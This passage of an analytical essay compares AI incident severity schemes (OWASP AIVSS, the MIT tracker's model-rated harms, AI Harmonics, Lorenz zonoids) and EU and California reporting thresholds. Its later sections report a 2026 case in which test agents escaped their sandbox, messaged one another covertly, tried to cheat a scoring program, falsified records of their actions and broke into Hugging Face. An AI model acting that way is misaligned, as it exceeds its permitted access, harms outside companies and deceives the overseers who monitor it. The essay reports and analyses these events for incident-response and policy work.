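The scores also match the survey poorly. The contributors' top three categories rank joint third, seventh and last by score. This is weak evidence against the formula, because the contributors ranked whole categories while each score describes a single scenario, and the scenario about wrong answers is mild. But the survey doesn't support the formula either. Its respondents had also helped to write the framework, although OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal".

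The categories' average ratings were close together, spanning 31 per cent of the possible range. OWASP takes this as further evidence that the risks are tightly connected and need a score with many factors, but disagreement among contributors would produce the same pattern. If half of them ranked a risk first and half ranked it last, its average would land in the middle.

### Reading the score by its band

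OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal and tells users not to average them across flaws. This is good advice, but the formula itself averages ten ordinal factor ratings and then multiplies the result by a distance on the CVSS scale.

OWASP also tells users to go by the band and ignore decimals within it. By this rule, 9.4 and 9.7 are equivalent because both are Critical, while 6.8 and 7.2 are meaningfully different because one is Medium and the other High. The arithmetic can point the other way. The flaws below all have published demonstrations:

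| Scores | CVSS of both flaws | Factor sums | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 and 7.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 and 6.5 | One half-step on one factor |
| 9.4 and 9.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 and 8.0 | Five half-steps |

In this case, two raters disagreeing slightly about one factor could produce the difference that OWASP calls meaningful, while the difference it dismisses would take much more disagreement. Half-steps change the score less near the top of the scale because the gap to 10 is smaller there.

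In one of OWASP's own examples, the steered assistant scores 7.1, just inside High. It gets a full 1 for self-modification because the attack changes its goals, but the scoring guide reserves a 1 for agents that can change their tools or how they operate, or that can write and run code. A rating of 0.5 seems closer to the guide and would lower the score to 6.7, which is Medium.

A boundary can still matter if the organisation has decided to fix every High this month. The rule should then be applied consistently, even though a score of 7.2 isn't measurably worse than 6.8. The bands also leave a triage team with many ties, including the seven examples rated Critical. OWASP is drafting a decision tree based on SSVC to use alongside the bands.

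### Whether raters agree and the score predicts anything

The only test of rater agreement so far seems to have used version 0.5, which had a different formula. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They scored 48 threats to it, then had eight other experts rate a selection. The experts chose the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5 per cent).

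That figure is high, but the bands are wide, and only 8 of the 48 threats reached High in any of the setups studied. If most of the selected threats were in the same band, the experts would have agreed often by chance. The experts also had extra rules to follow. For example, Aviv and colleagues allowed points for self-modification only if an agent could change its own code, instructions, settings or policy. Rules like this probably help, and OWASP could adopt them.

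Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then applied the two multipliers. This could lower a serious flaw's score just because the agent was simple. One of the 48 threats, the reuse of a customer's payment authorisation, had a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4, but its final score was 6.3. The same inputs give 9.3 in version 0.8, which moves the threat from Medium to Critical.

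The new formula fixes that fault but makes it harder to tell one setup from another. If several agents can reuse the authorisation at once, the factor sum rises to 5. This increase added 0.4 points under the old formula but adds only 0.1 under the new one.

Nobody seems to have tested whether high AIVSS scores predict attacks or losses, but the records needed for such a test are starting to exist. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has sorted 451 incidents into the categories of OWASP's top ten list for agents, which largely comes from the AIVSS categories. It uses the categories only to index how the incidents happened. Researchers could score the flaws behind these incidents without knowing the outcomes, then check whether the flaws that did more damage or recurred had higher scores. They would need to separate real incidents from research demonstrations, since the registry includes both.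 Comparing whole categories would be less useful, because 350 of the incidents belong to more than one.

### A score that starts from the worst harm

Mukesh Kumar Singh's *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification* (2026) proposes a different way to combine ratings, this one for incidents. It gives each kind of harm a weight and starts from the highest weight present in the incident. The other harms add half of their combined weight, up to a fixed cap. The proposal appears on Technical Disclosure Commons, a site where inventors publish ideas so that nobody can patent them.

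The invented incidents below use weights from 1 to 10 and a cap of 3:

| Harms in the incident | Plain sum | Worst harm plus capped extras |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 7, 6 | 13 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| 7, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 31 | 7 + 3 = 10 |

A plain sum ranks five minor harms above one severe harm. The cap prevents this, as Singh intends, but it also makes an incident with five serious harms tie with one that has two, because the score ignores everything past the cap. The Injury Severity Score also stops counting after three body regions, but its designers tested it against deaths. Nobody has tested the weights or the cap here that way.

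The score accounts for the number of people affected separately, by applying the larger of two multipliers, one for the population affected and one for how far the damage spread. Multiplying the two together would count the same spread twice when they overlap. But because a mild harm starts with a low weight, one that affects millions of people can rank high only if the population multiplier is large enough to compensate.

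A last adjustment can only lower the score, depending on how confident investigators are about the cause, how far the investigation has got and how good the evidence is. This keeps a dramatic but poorly supported report from being ranked at the top. It also lowers the scores of harms that build up slowly, such as a chatbot user's worsening depression, because their cause is usually hard to establish. Singh's companion disclosure, *Cryptographic Hash-Based Incident Deduplication with Architecturally-Separated Acute and Chronic Harm Classification*, tracks sudden and slow harms separately within one incident record, partly because they differ in how long they take to detect and what evidence they leave.

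The adjustment also penalises new reports, which have had the least investigation. A possibly severe incident with weak evidence may be the one that most needs an investigator. The scheme requires a person to review low-confidence cases, but that rule seems to apply only to deciding whether a regulator needs to know.

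## The MIT AI Incident Tracker: harm rated by a language model

To score a flaw under OWASP's scheme, someone has to rate ten features of the agent as well as the flaw itself. The MIT AI Incident Tracker leaves the rating to a language model. It takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and has classified 1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

The tracker is for studying patterns in past incidents, not for triaging new ones. But a triage team could also use a language model to rate its reports, since rating thousands of them by hand would take hundreds of hours.

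### From news report to rating

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes an early version of the pipeline, which called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice for each incident:

1. The model summarised the reports on the incident, identified the harms and classified the type and cause of the risk.
2. In a separate call, the model rated the severity of each harm. It saw only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes.

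The model also wrote a short reason for each decision, and the tool gave each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information. Because the work is split, the second call can't rate a harm that the first one missed. A company called Arcola AI now runs the pipeline.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories of harm, each with five severity levels: Negligible, Minor, Substantial, Severe and Catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* gives a framework for identifying and describing harms but leaves their severity and spread to future versions, so Mylius added the levels. MIT later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation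 and abuse.

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, published descriptions of the levels for a survey of experts. They build on the work of CSET and Mylius, so the tracker's own descriptions are probably similar. Two of the categories are:

| Level | Physical harm | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | No impact to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
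| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Global democratic collapse |

The level names can mislead. An accident that paralyses someone for life is rated Minor, and so is interference in an election. Because the scale extends up to the end of humanity, most real incidents fall into the bottom three levels, which leaves few levels for sorting them.

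The financial loss levels mostly rise in 100-fold steps. Level 2 runs from $10,000 to $1 million, level 3 from $1 million to $100 million, and level 4 from $100 million to $10 billion. Level 5 starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

### Direct, indirect and inferred harm

The tracker's data export splits each severity rating into direct, indirect and inferred severity. Direct severity covers harm that the incident caused immediately, indirect severity covers secondary harm, and inferred severity covers harm that the model deduces from the information about the incident. If a clinic's chatbot leaks patient records, the loss of privacy is a direct harm, and the theft of money by fraudsters who later use the records is an indirect one. If no report mentions distress but the model concludes that patients probably suffered some, that harm is inferred. *Measuring AI harms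 with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the export of 10 June 2026, which covers 1,498 incidents and the original ten categories.

Each incident therefore has 30 ratings. A few of them for the first three incidents in the database show how they look:

| Incident | Physical, direct | Malicious content, direct | Privacy, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing videos on a children's app | 1 | 3 | 1 |
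| Warehouse robot punctures a can of bear spray | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 4 for the crashes fits the survey's description, since 346 people died. It is harder to explain why the export gives ten incidents a 5 for direct financial loss, which in the survey means at least $100 billion. The stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly cut the value of American shares by about $1 trillion, might qualify, but it is hard to think of nine others. Either the tracker defines level 5 more loosely than the survey does, or the model has overrated some of the incidents that would go to the top of a triage queue.

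### Whether it agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other

According to the tracker's pages, its agreement with expert consensus is "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts", and an article is forthcoming. However, a systematic validation study has not yet been completed, according to the overview page. The closest published evidence is a pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

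Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents, and each rated the severity of every incident in the ten original categories. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, well below the roughly 0.5 to 0.6 that hospital staff reached on written scenarios. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus. Eight language models rated the same incidents, and several agreed with that consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other.

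So the claim has some support, but a kappa of 0.31 is a low standard. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that most clearly exceeded it, but it was also the least consistent model in the study. When it classified the same incident three times, its answers matched only 69 per cent of the time, averaged over severity and four other classifications.

The comparison also favours the models, because it measures their agreement with the reviewers' consensus but the reviewers' agreement with each other. Suppose each reviewer gets 80 per cent of ratings right, their mistakes are unrelated, and their consensus is always right. Both reviewers are right on only 64 per cent of ratings, so they agree on little more than that. A model that is also right 80 per cent of the time agrees with the consensus on 80 per cent of ratings, so it looks better than the reviewers when it is only as good. A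 model that is right 70 per cent of the time could still match the human baseline. Comparing the model with each reviewer's first answers would be fairer.

Kappa can be low even when reviewers mostly agree, if nearly all the ratings are the same, and most severity ratings are Negligible. The update gives one kappa for all ten categories, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed about deaths or about democratic norms. The test did not include the three newer categories. It used only 10 incidents, chosen to cover different kinds of risk, so it provides little evidence about whether a model recognises the rare severe case.

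Mylius estimated from earlier spot-checks that about 20 per cent of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's, more often in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. On the survey's scale for financial loss, two levels can mean a 10,000-fold difference. Some ratings were much further off, partly because the original reports were inconsistent or lacked detail.

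### Errors that every run repeats

Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistent model in the pilot, gave the same answer 94 per cent of the time when it classified an incident repeatedly. This is useful because an incident's place in the queue shouldn't depend on when the model was run. But repeating a rating only reveals random errors. Suppose a company exposed "customer data" and the incident report omits how many people were affected. The model treats the leak as small and gives privacy a 2 on each of three runs. If the leak covered 2 million people, the right rating is a 4, and all three ratings are wrong.

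Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they can share the same mistakes. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people and nine language models judged online comments on ten questions related to hate speech. On nine of the ten, the models agreed with one another more than the people did. On the question of whether a comment was hate speech, the models' agreement with one another was the second highest of the ten, but their agreement with the typical human answer was the lowest. A triage team that treated a unanimous vote by the models as a sign of accuracy would have been most misled on that question.

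Changing the model can also change the scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 school essays. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and the models varied in harshness 8 to 15 times as much as trained human graders. All five changes from one version of a model to another shifted the grades, by up to 133 points. Incident severity scores probably shift in a similar way, so if a tracker switched models in July, a later rise in severity might come from the new model.

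MIT plans to reclassify every incident when it changes its model, which keeps the ratings comparable. A triage team could do the same with its open cases. It could also test each new version of its model on a fixed set of incidents with agreed ratings before relying on it.

Models may also weigh kinds of harm differently from people. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared how people and models scored mistakes in picture descriptions. People's scores for getting a colour wrong and getting someone's age wrong were about 20 points apart on average, while those from OpenAI's GPT-4o were only 2 points apart. If a model similarly fails to separate the severity of, say, harassment and financial loss, it will rate every harassment case too high or every one too low.

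*MHSafeEval* (2026) provides evidence closer to AI incidents. It tested a model's severity ratings on 100 counselling conversations. Two experts judged whether each counsellor's reply was harmful, and the researchers counted a reply as harmful according to the model if it rated the severity 2 or more. The model caught over 90 per cent of the replies that the experts called harmful, but its agreement with them, measured by kappa, was only between 0.33 and 0.39, which suggests that it also flagged many harmless replies. That may be acceptable for a first check, where missing a serious case is worse than reading an extra one. Because the test only compared harmful with harmless, it can't show whether the model can distinguish a severity of 3 from a 5.

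The type of report also matters. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents by type. Most came from security advisories, which read like engineering documents, and 342 came from news-style summaries of AI harms. The researchers treat their counts for the news-style group as less reliable. The tracker mainly uses news-style reports, while a company triaging its own agents would have logs, so its model might do better.

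### What the reports leave out

The tracker lists three limits of its data. People choose whether to report an incident, so the sample is biased. The reports also vary in quality and detail. Because the scale rates one incident at a time, it misses harms that build up over many events, such as people losing their jobs to AI.

The last of these limits comes from the source material, because better severity ratings can't correct for incidents that nobody reported. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. In the June 2026 export, only 24 of the 1,498 incidents are in the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harms, compared with 567 involving malicious actors.

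Mengesha and colleagues also show that a single entry can cover many incidents. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, the model found 12 matching entries and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations. Six entries described individual people and three described safety tests. The other three were composite reports, including one about an OpenAI statement on its users, and presumably account for nearly all of the total. If each entry receives one severity rating, the OpenAI statement is treated as one incident.

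A separate category for psychological harm helps with an individual case, such as a user whose distress deepens, because the model no longer has to classify it as another kind of harm. But it doesn't make it easier to detect that thousands of mild cases have the same cause.

### No reported harm, stored as Negligible

The tracker also rates a harm as Negligible if no report mentions it. A 1 for privacy can therefore mean at least three things:

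- investigators checked, and no personal data leaked
- a little data leaked, and the company contained it
- nobody has looked

A triage team would close the first case and perhaps the second, but the third may need an investigator most. New incidents will often fall into the third group, because the first report rarely covers every harm.

The model doesn't seem to use 0 to mean "no harm", although the export contains some 0s. Almost every incident is rated 1 for direct environmental damage, though the great majority have nothing to do with the environment.

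The tracker's severity scale has no "Unclear/unknown" option, but *CSETv0*, an early human-rated classification for the same AI Incident Database, did. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and they put 16 incidents under "Unclear/unknown", compared with 6 under Severe. The tracker's confidence ratings and notes on missing information partly make up for the missing option, but anyone who sorts by severity alone won't see them. A separate code for "not reported" would be better.

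Near misses have the same problem. An agent that gets into a hospital's systems and leaves without taking or changing anything could get 13 ratings of Negligible, the same as a chatbot that misquotes the price of a cheap item.

### Thirteen ratings reduced to one

To show an incident's overall severity, the MIT AI Risk Initiative uses its highest rating in any category. It also offers a list sorted that way. This rule needs the levels to be comparable across categories, but Mylius explicitly doesn't claim that they are. The survey's descriptions show why. These invented incidents all get a 3:

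| Incident | Physical | Financial | Privacy | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose recommendation kills a patient | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fraudsters use a cloned voice to steal $2 million | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| An app leaks the names and addresses of 5,000 users | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A hijacked agent causes 40 deaths, a $50 million loss and a leak of 900,000 records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All four incidents have the same highest rating, though the last is plainly worse than the others. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies MIT's scale in a similar way. A rating of 4 or 5 in any category is enough to escalate an incident, but no number of 3s is enough on severity alone.

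Taking the highest rating also turns a small error rate in each category into a large one overall. Suppose an incident did no harm, but in each category the model has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly giving it a 2. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 13 ratings is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49 per cent. With the original ten categories, it would have been 40 per cent. Adding three categories could therefore make incidents look more severe on average even if the incidents had not changed.

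A team can keep most of the information by showing all 13 ratings and using the highest rating only to decide who looks first. It could also break ties by counting how many categories reach that level. This would put the hijacked agent first, though the other three would still tie.

### AI Harmonics: a score for categories of harm

Two recent methods try to rank harms without treating ordinal levels as quantities. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), the earlier of the two, ranks whole categories of harm, such as physical or financial harm, by a score called AIH, which runs from 0 to 1.

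To calculate it, the analyst puts the severity levels in order from least to most severe and finds the share of a category's cases at each one. The next step is to draw a curve. For each level, the horizontal position is the share of cases at or below that level, and the vertical position is the level's rank divided by the number of levels. AIH is the area under the curve. If straight lines connect the points, the area simplifies to:

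$$AIH = \frac{\text{average rank} - 0.5}{\text{number of levels}}$$

Two invented categories with ten cases each show how it works:

| Category | Cases at level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average rank | AIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.43 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

Y ranks higher, although all the worst cases are in X. The score averages ranks, which are evenly spaced, so it assumes that the step from level 1 to 2 matters as much as the step from 2 to 3. If the levels stood for harms of 1, 10 and 100, X would average 40.6 and Y only 10. Relabelling the levels with those numbers wouldn't change the score, because it uses ranks and ignores the labels. In that sense, the score depends only on the order of the levels, as Vei and colleagues say.

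The order of the levels alone doesn't determine which of the two categories is worse, because Y has more cases at level 2 or above, while X has more at level 3. It would if one category's share of cases at or above each level were at least as large as the other's.

Vei and colleagues applied the score to 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, another public repository. The method ranks harms by which group of people they affect, and the annotations don't rate how badly anyone was hurt. A small loss to someone in a higher-placed group therefore always outranks a large loss to someone in a lower one. On this basis, political and physical harms scored highest, and the ranking stayed stable when the researchers varied the order of the groups and added errors to the annotations.

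Giudici and colleagues later applied AIH to the tracker's own severity ratings, which is closer to what a triage team would want. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest at 0.36, followed by civil rights at 0.32. Environmental harm scored lowest at 0.25, the score a category would get if all its incidents were rated 1 on the export's six-level scale, from 0 to 5.

### Lorenz zonoids: how unevenly the ratings spread

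The main method in the same paper uses a Lorenz zonoid to analyze direct, indirect and inferred ratings together. A Lorenz zonoid extends the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequal incomes are, to several quantities at once.

Giudici and colleagues illustrate the zonoid with five pairs, (1, 4), (2, 3), (4, 5), (5, 8) and (7, 9). The first numbers add up to 19 and the second to 29. The first two pairs make up 2/5 of the data, 3/19 of the first total and 7/29 of the second, and those three fractions are the coordinates of a point. The zonoid is the solid shape that encloses the points for all 32 possible selections of pairs. It would shrink to a straight line if the five pairs were identical, and it gets fatter as they become more unequal.

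The paper then measures the inequality with an index called the relative distance-Gini, based on the average distance between items. It is 0 when all the items are equal and always below 1. For the tracker's data, the items are the five severity levels, and the number of incidents at each level takes the place of income. The index therefore measures how unevenly a category's incidents are spread over the levels, without accounting for which levels are worse.

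The invented categories below have the same pattern of ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm:

| Ratings in the category | AIH | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| All Negligible | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Half Negligible, half Catastrophic | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Spread evenly over the five levels | 0.58 | 0 |
| All Catastrophic | 0.92 | 0.46 |

A category with only trivial incidents gets the same index as one with only catastrophes, and a higher index than one where half the incidents are catastrophes.

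This explains the paper's main result. Environmental harm has the highest index, at 0.461, followed by infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. Malicious content is last, at 0.359. This order is nearly the reverse of the AIH ranking for direct harm, and the order on the paper's second index is exactly the reverse. Environmental harm comes first because nearly all its ratings are Negligible. According to an earlier version of MIT's tracker page, only one incident was rated above Negligible for direct environmental damage.

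Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't by itself mean greater severity or importance. They attribute the difference between the two rankings to AIH treating direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, while the index combines them. But the two measures still disagree on the invented categories, whose ratings are identical for all three kinds of harm. The paper also suggests that the categories with the highest index may deserve closer attention when people set priorities. For this data, that means starting with the harms the tracker has hardly recorded.

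Neither method can order a queue of single incidents. For one incident with one rating, AIH is that rating on a different scale. The distance-Gini is 0.46 for any incident whose direct, indirect and inferred ratings are equal, whether they are all 1 or all 5. To compare groups of incidents, a team could report the share of incidents in each category that reached level 3 or above. This share is easy to understand and requires no assumption about the distance between levels.

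## The Hugging Face breach and the legal thresholds for reporting

The MIT tracker and the other schemes rate incidents that someone has already reported. Lawmakers decide which incidents a company must report, and they mostly use thresholds instead of scores. The company has to tell a regulator by a deadline about any incident that meets a definition, but may keep other incidents to itself. A reporting threshold is therefore an escalation gate, and most current thresholds for AI depend on realised harm.

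In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in hurt nobody and did little known damage, but the agents' actions could have done far more, which makes the incident a hard case for any reporting threshold based on harm.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength, and it intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examine the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave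 messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat the scoring program. The attack grew out of these attempts. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway.

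OpenAI's own technical report shows that staff had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission | No response described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
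| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, which had crashed | Took the service offline, added fixes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI saw suspicious activity and linked it to the break-in | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

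Hugging Face had by then detected the intrusion, shut it down and published a notice about it, without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's.

The advice of 27 June was a triage decision that looks bad now. That judgment may partly reflect outcome bias, since the staff on call had an alert about a hacking test, where agents were expected to hack. The events of 5 July are harder to excuse, because by then agents had taken over a system they were only supposed to fetch software from. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see at the time why the messages between agents mattered.

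### How bad it was

The agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had administrator powers in one part of the company's systems. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether they had reached any customer's or partner's data (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). A second company, Modal Labs, said an OpenAI agent had also accessed its systems (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

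So the realised harm was limited. The potential harm depends on how one describes the failure, as with the visa applications. An intruder with that much access might have altered a model that thousands of companies then downloaded. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), many security experts are less alarmed and say that basic security controls could have prevented many such incidents.

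The two views are compatible because they describe different failures. One describes a company that secured its test badly, in which case the remedy is better security and the worst case is another break-in of about this size. The other describes hundreds of agents cooperating for days on something they knew was outside their task, and its worst case is much larger. Wijk and colleagues have some evidence for the second description. The agents reached goals together that none could have reached alone, and some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. They also worked out how to falsify records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

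The investigation had limits. OpenAI set its scope, which left out the company's own response and its plans to fix the problem. The three investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they say these agents are often unreliable.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

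- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broader than it looks, but the harm still has to happen. Near misses don't count.

The breach doesn't easily fit any of the four outcomes. Nobody was hurt, and no account describes an irreversible disruption. If the agents reached personal data, a lawyer could argue that the third outcome applies, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The theft of private code could also count as serious harm to property, but the act doesn't define how much harm is serious.

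The deadlines come from two places. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or to decide who gets credit. Its duties won't apply to most of these until December 2027, according to Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, and an agent in a hacking test isn't one of them anyway. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55 instead, which is already in force and requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, turns that phrase into days:

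| Outcome | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 also sets a two-day limit for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. Both sets of deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, and the company can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

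The five-day deadline matters most here because the code treats serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, which fits a break-in at another company much better than any of the act's four outcomes does. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI policy research group, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities. It gives neither the date nor the legal basis, but the code is the most likely reason. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, so the five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July.

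The act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. This might have given OpenAI an argument for not reporting the breach, since an unreleased research model did most of the hacking. However, the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not an unreleased prototype.

### A report that OpenAI may not have owed

A second case shows how uncertain the EU's reporting threshold is. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki and some other public websites as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after a Reuters report that said the company's leaders had known for weeks. Hennis concludes that the wiki episode led to none of the four outcomes listed in Article 3(49).

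OpenAI still filed a serious incident report with the European Commission. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that a clause in the code makes such reports easier to file. In it, signatories agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company in doubt has less reason to argue that an event falls below the reporting threshold.

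OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and followed the procedures for one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company saw the wiki episode as a research finding. Yet agents did much the same thing in both cases, leaving messages for one another where nobody had intended them to. The harm to an outside company determined which team responded and how fast.

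The code does cover events below the reporting threshold. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. They do not have to report each near miss to EU regulators. Companies track near misses themselves, so outsiders depend on them to recognise one.

### California's two definitions

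California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The act also defines "catastrophic risk", and commentators sometimes run the two terms together. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. This definition mostly governs what developers have to plan for and assess in advance.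 A critical safety incident is what they have to report, and it can be much smaller. There are four kinds:

| Kind of critical safety incident | The breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
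| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

One injury is enough for the first and third kinds of incident, and the fourth requires no harm. The figure of 50 people matters only for the second kind and for the fourth, where it applies to potential harm.

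At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". An office spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the act isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. As reported, neither of them went through the four kinds one by one. The reasoning is obvious for the first three, but the fourth deserves more attention than it got.

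The fourth kind of incident in the act is a model deceiving its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* leaves this kind out, saying that the act covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or do catastrophic harm. It also says that the act excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. ExploitGym tests for hacking, not deception, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply when agents falsify their own records during the test.

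The state still has a reasonable case. The agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as the developer's "controls or monitoring". The falsified passages were also small, and they would have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But whether the incident met the threshold is a matter of judgment, and officials announced that it did not 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings from the transcripts.

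During the bill's passage, lawmakers deliberately limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the tech industry weakened the bill. Since the breach, however, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

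### New York and the bill California rejected

Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025, an incident could be reportable even if it caused no harm. Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of the controls on a model. The event only had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar test. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

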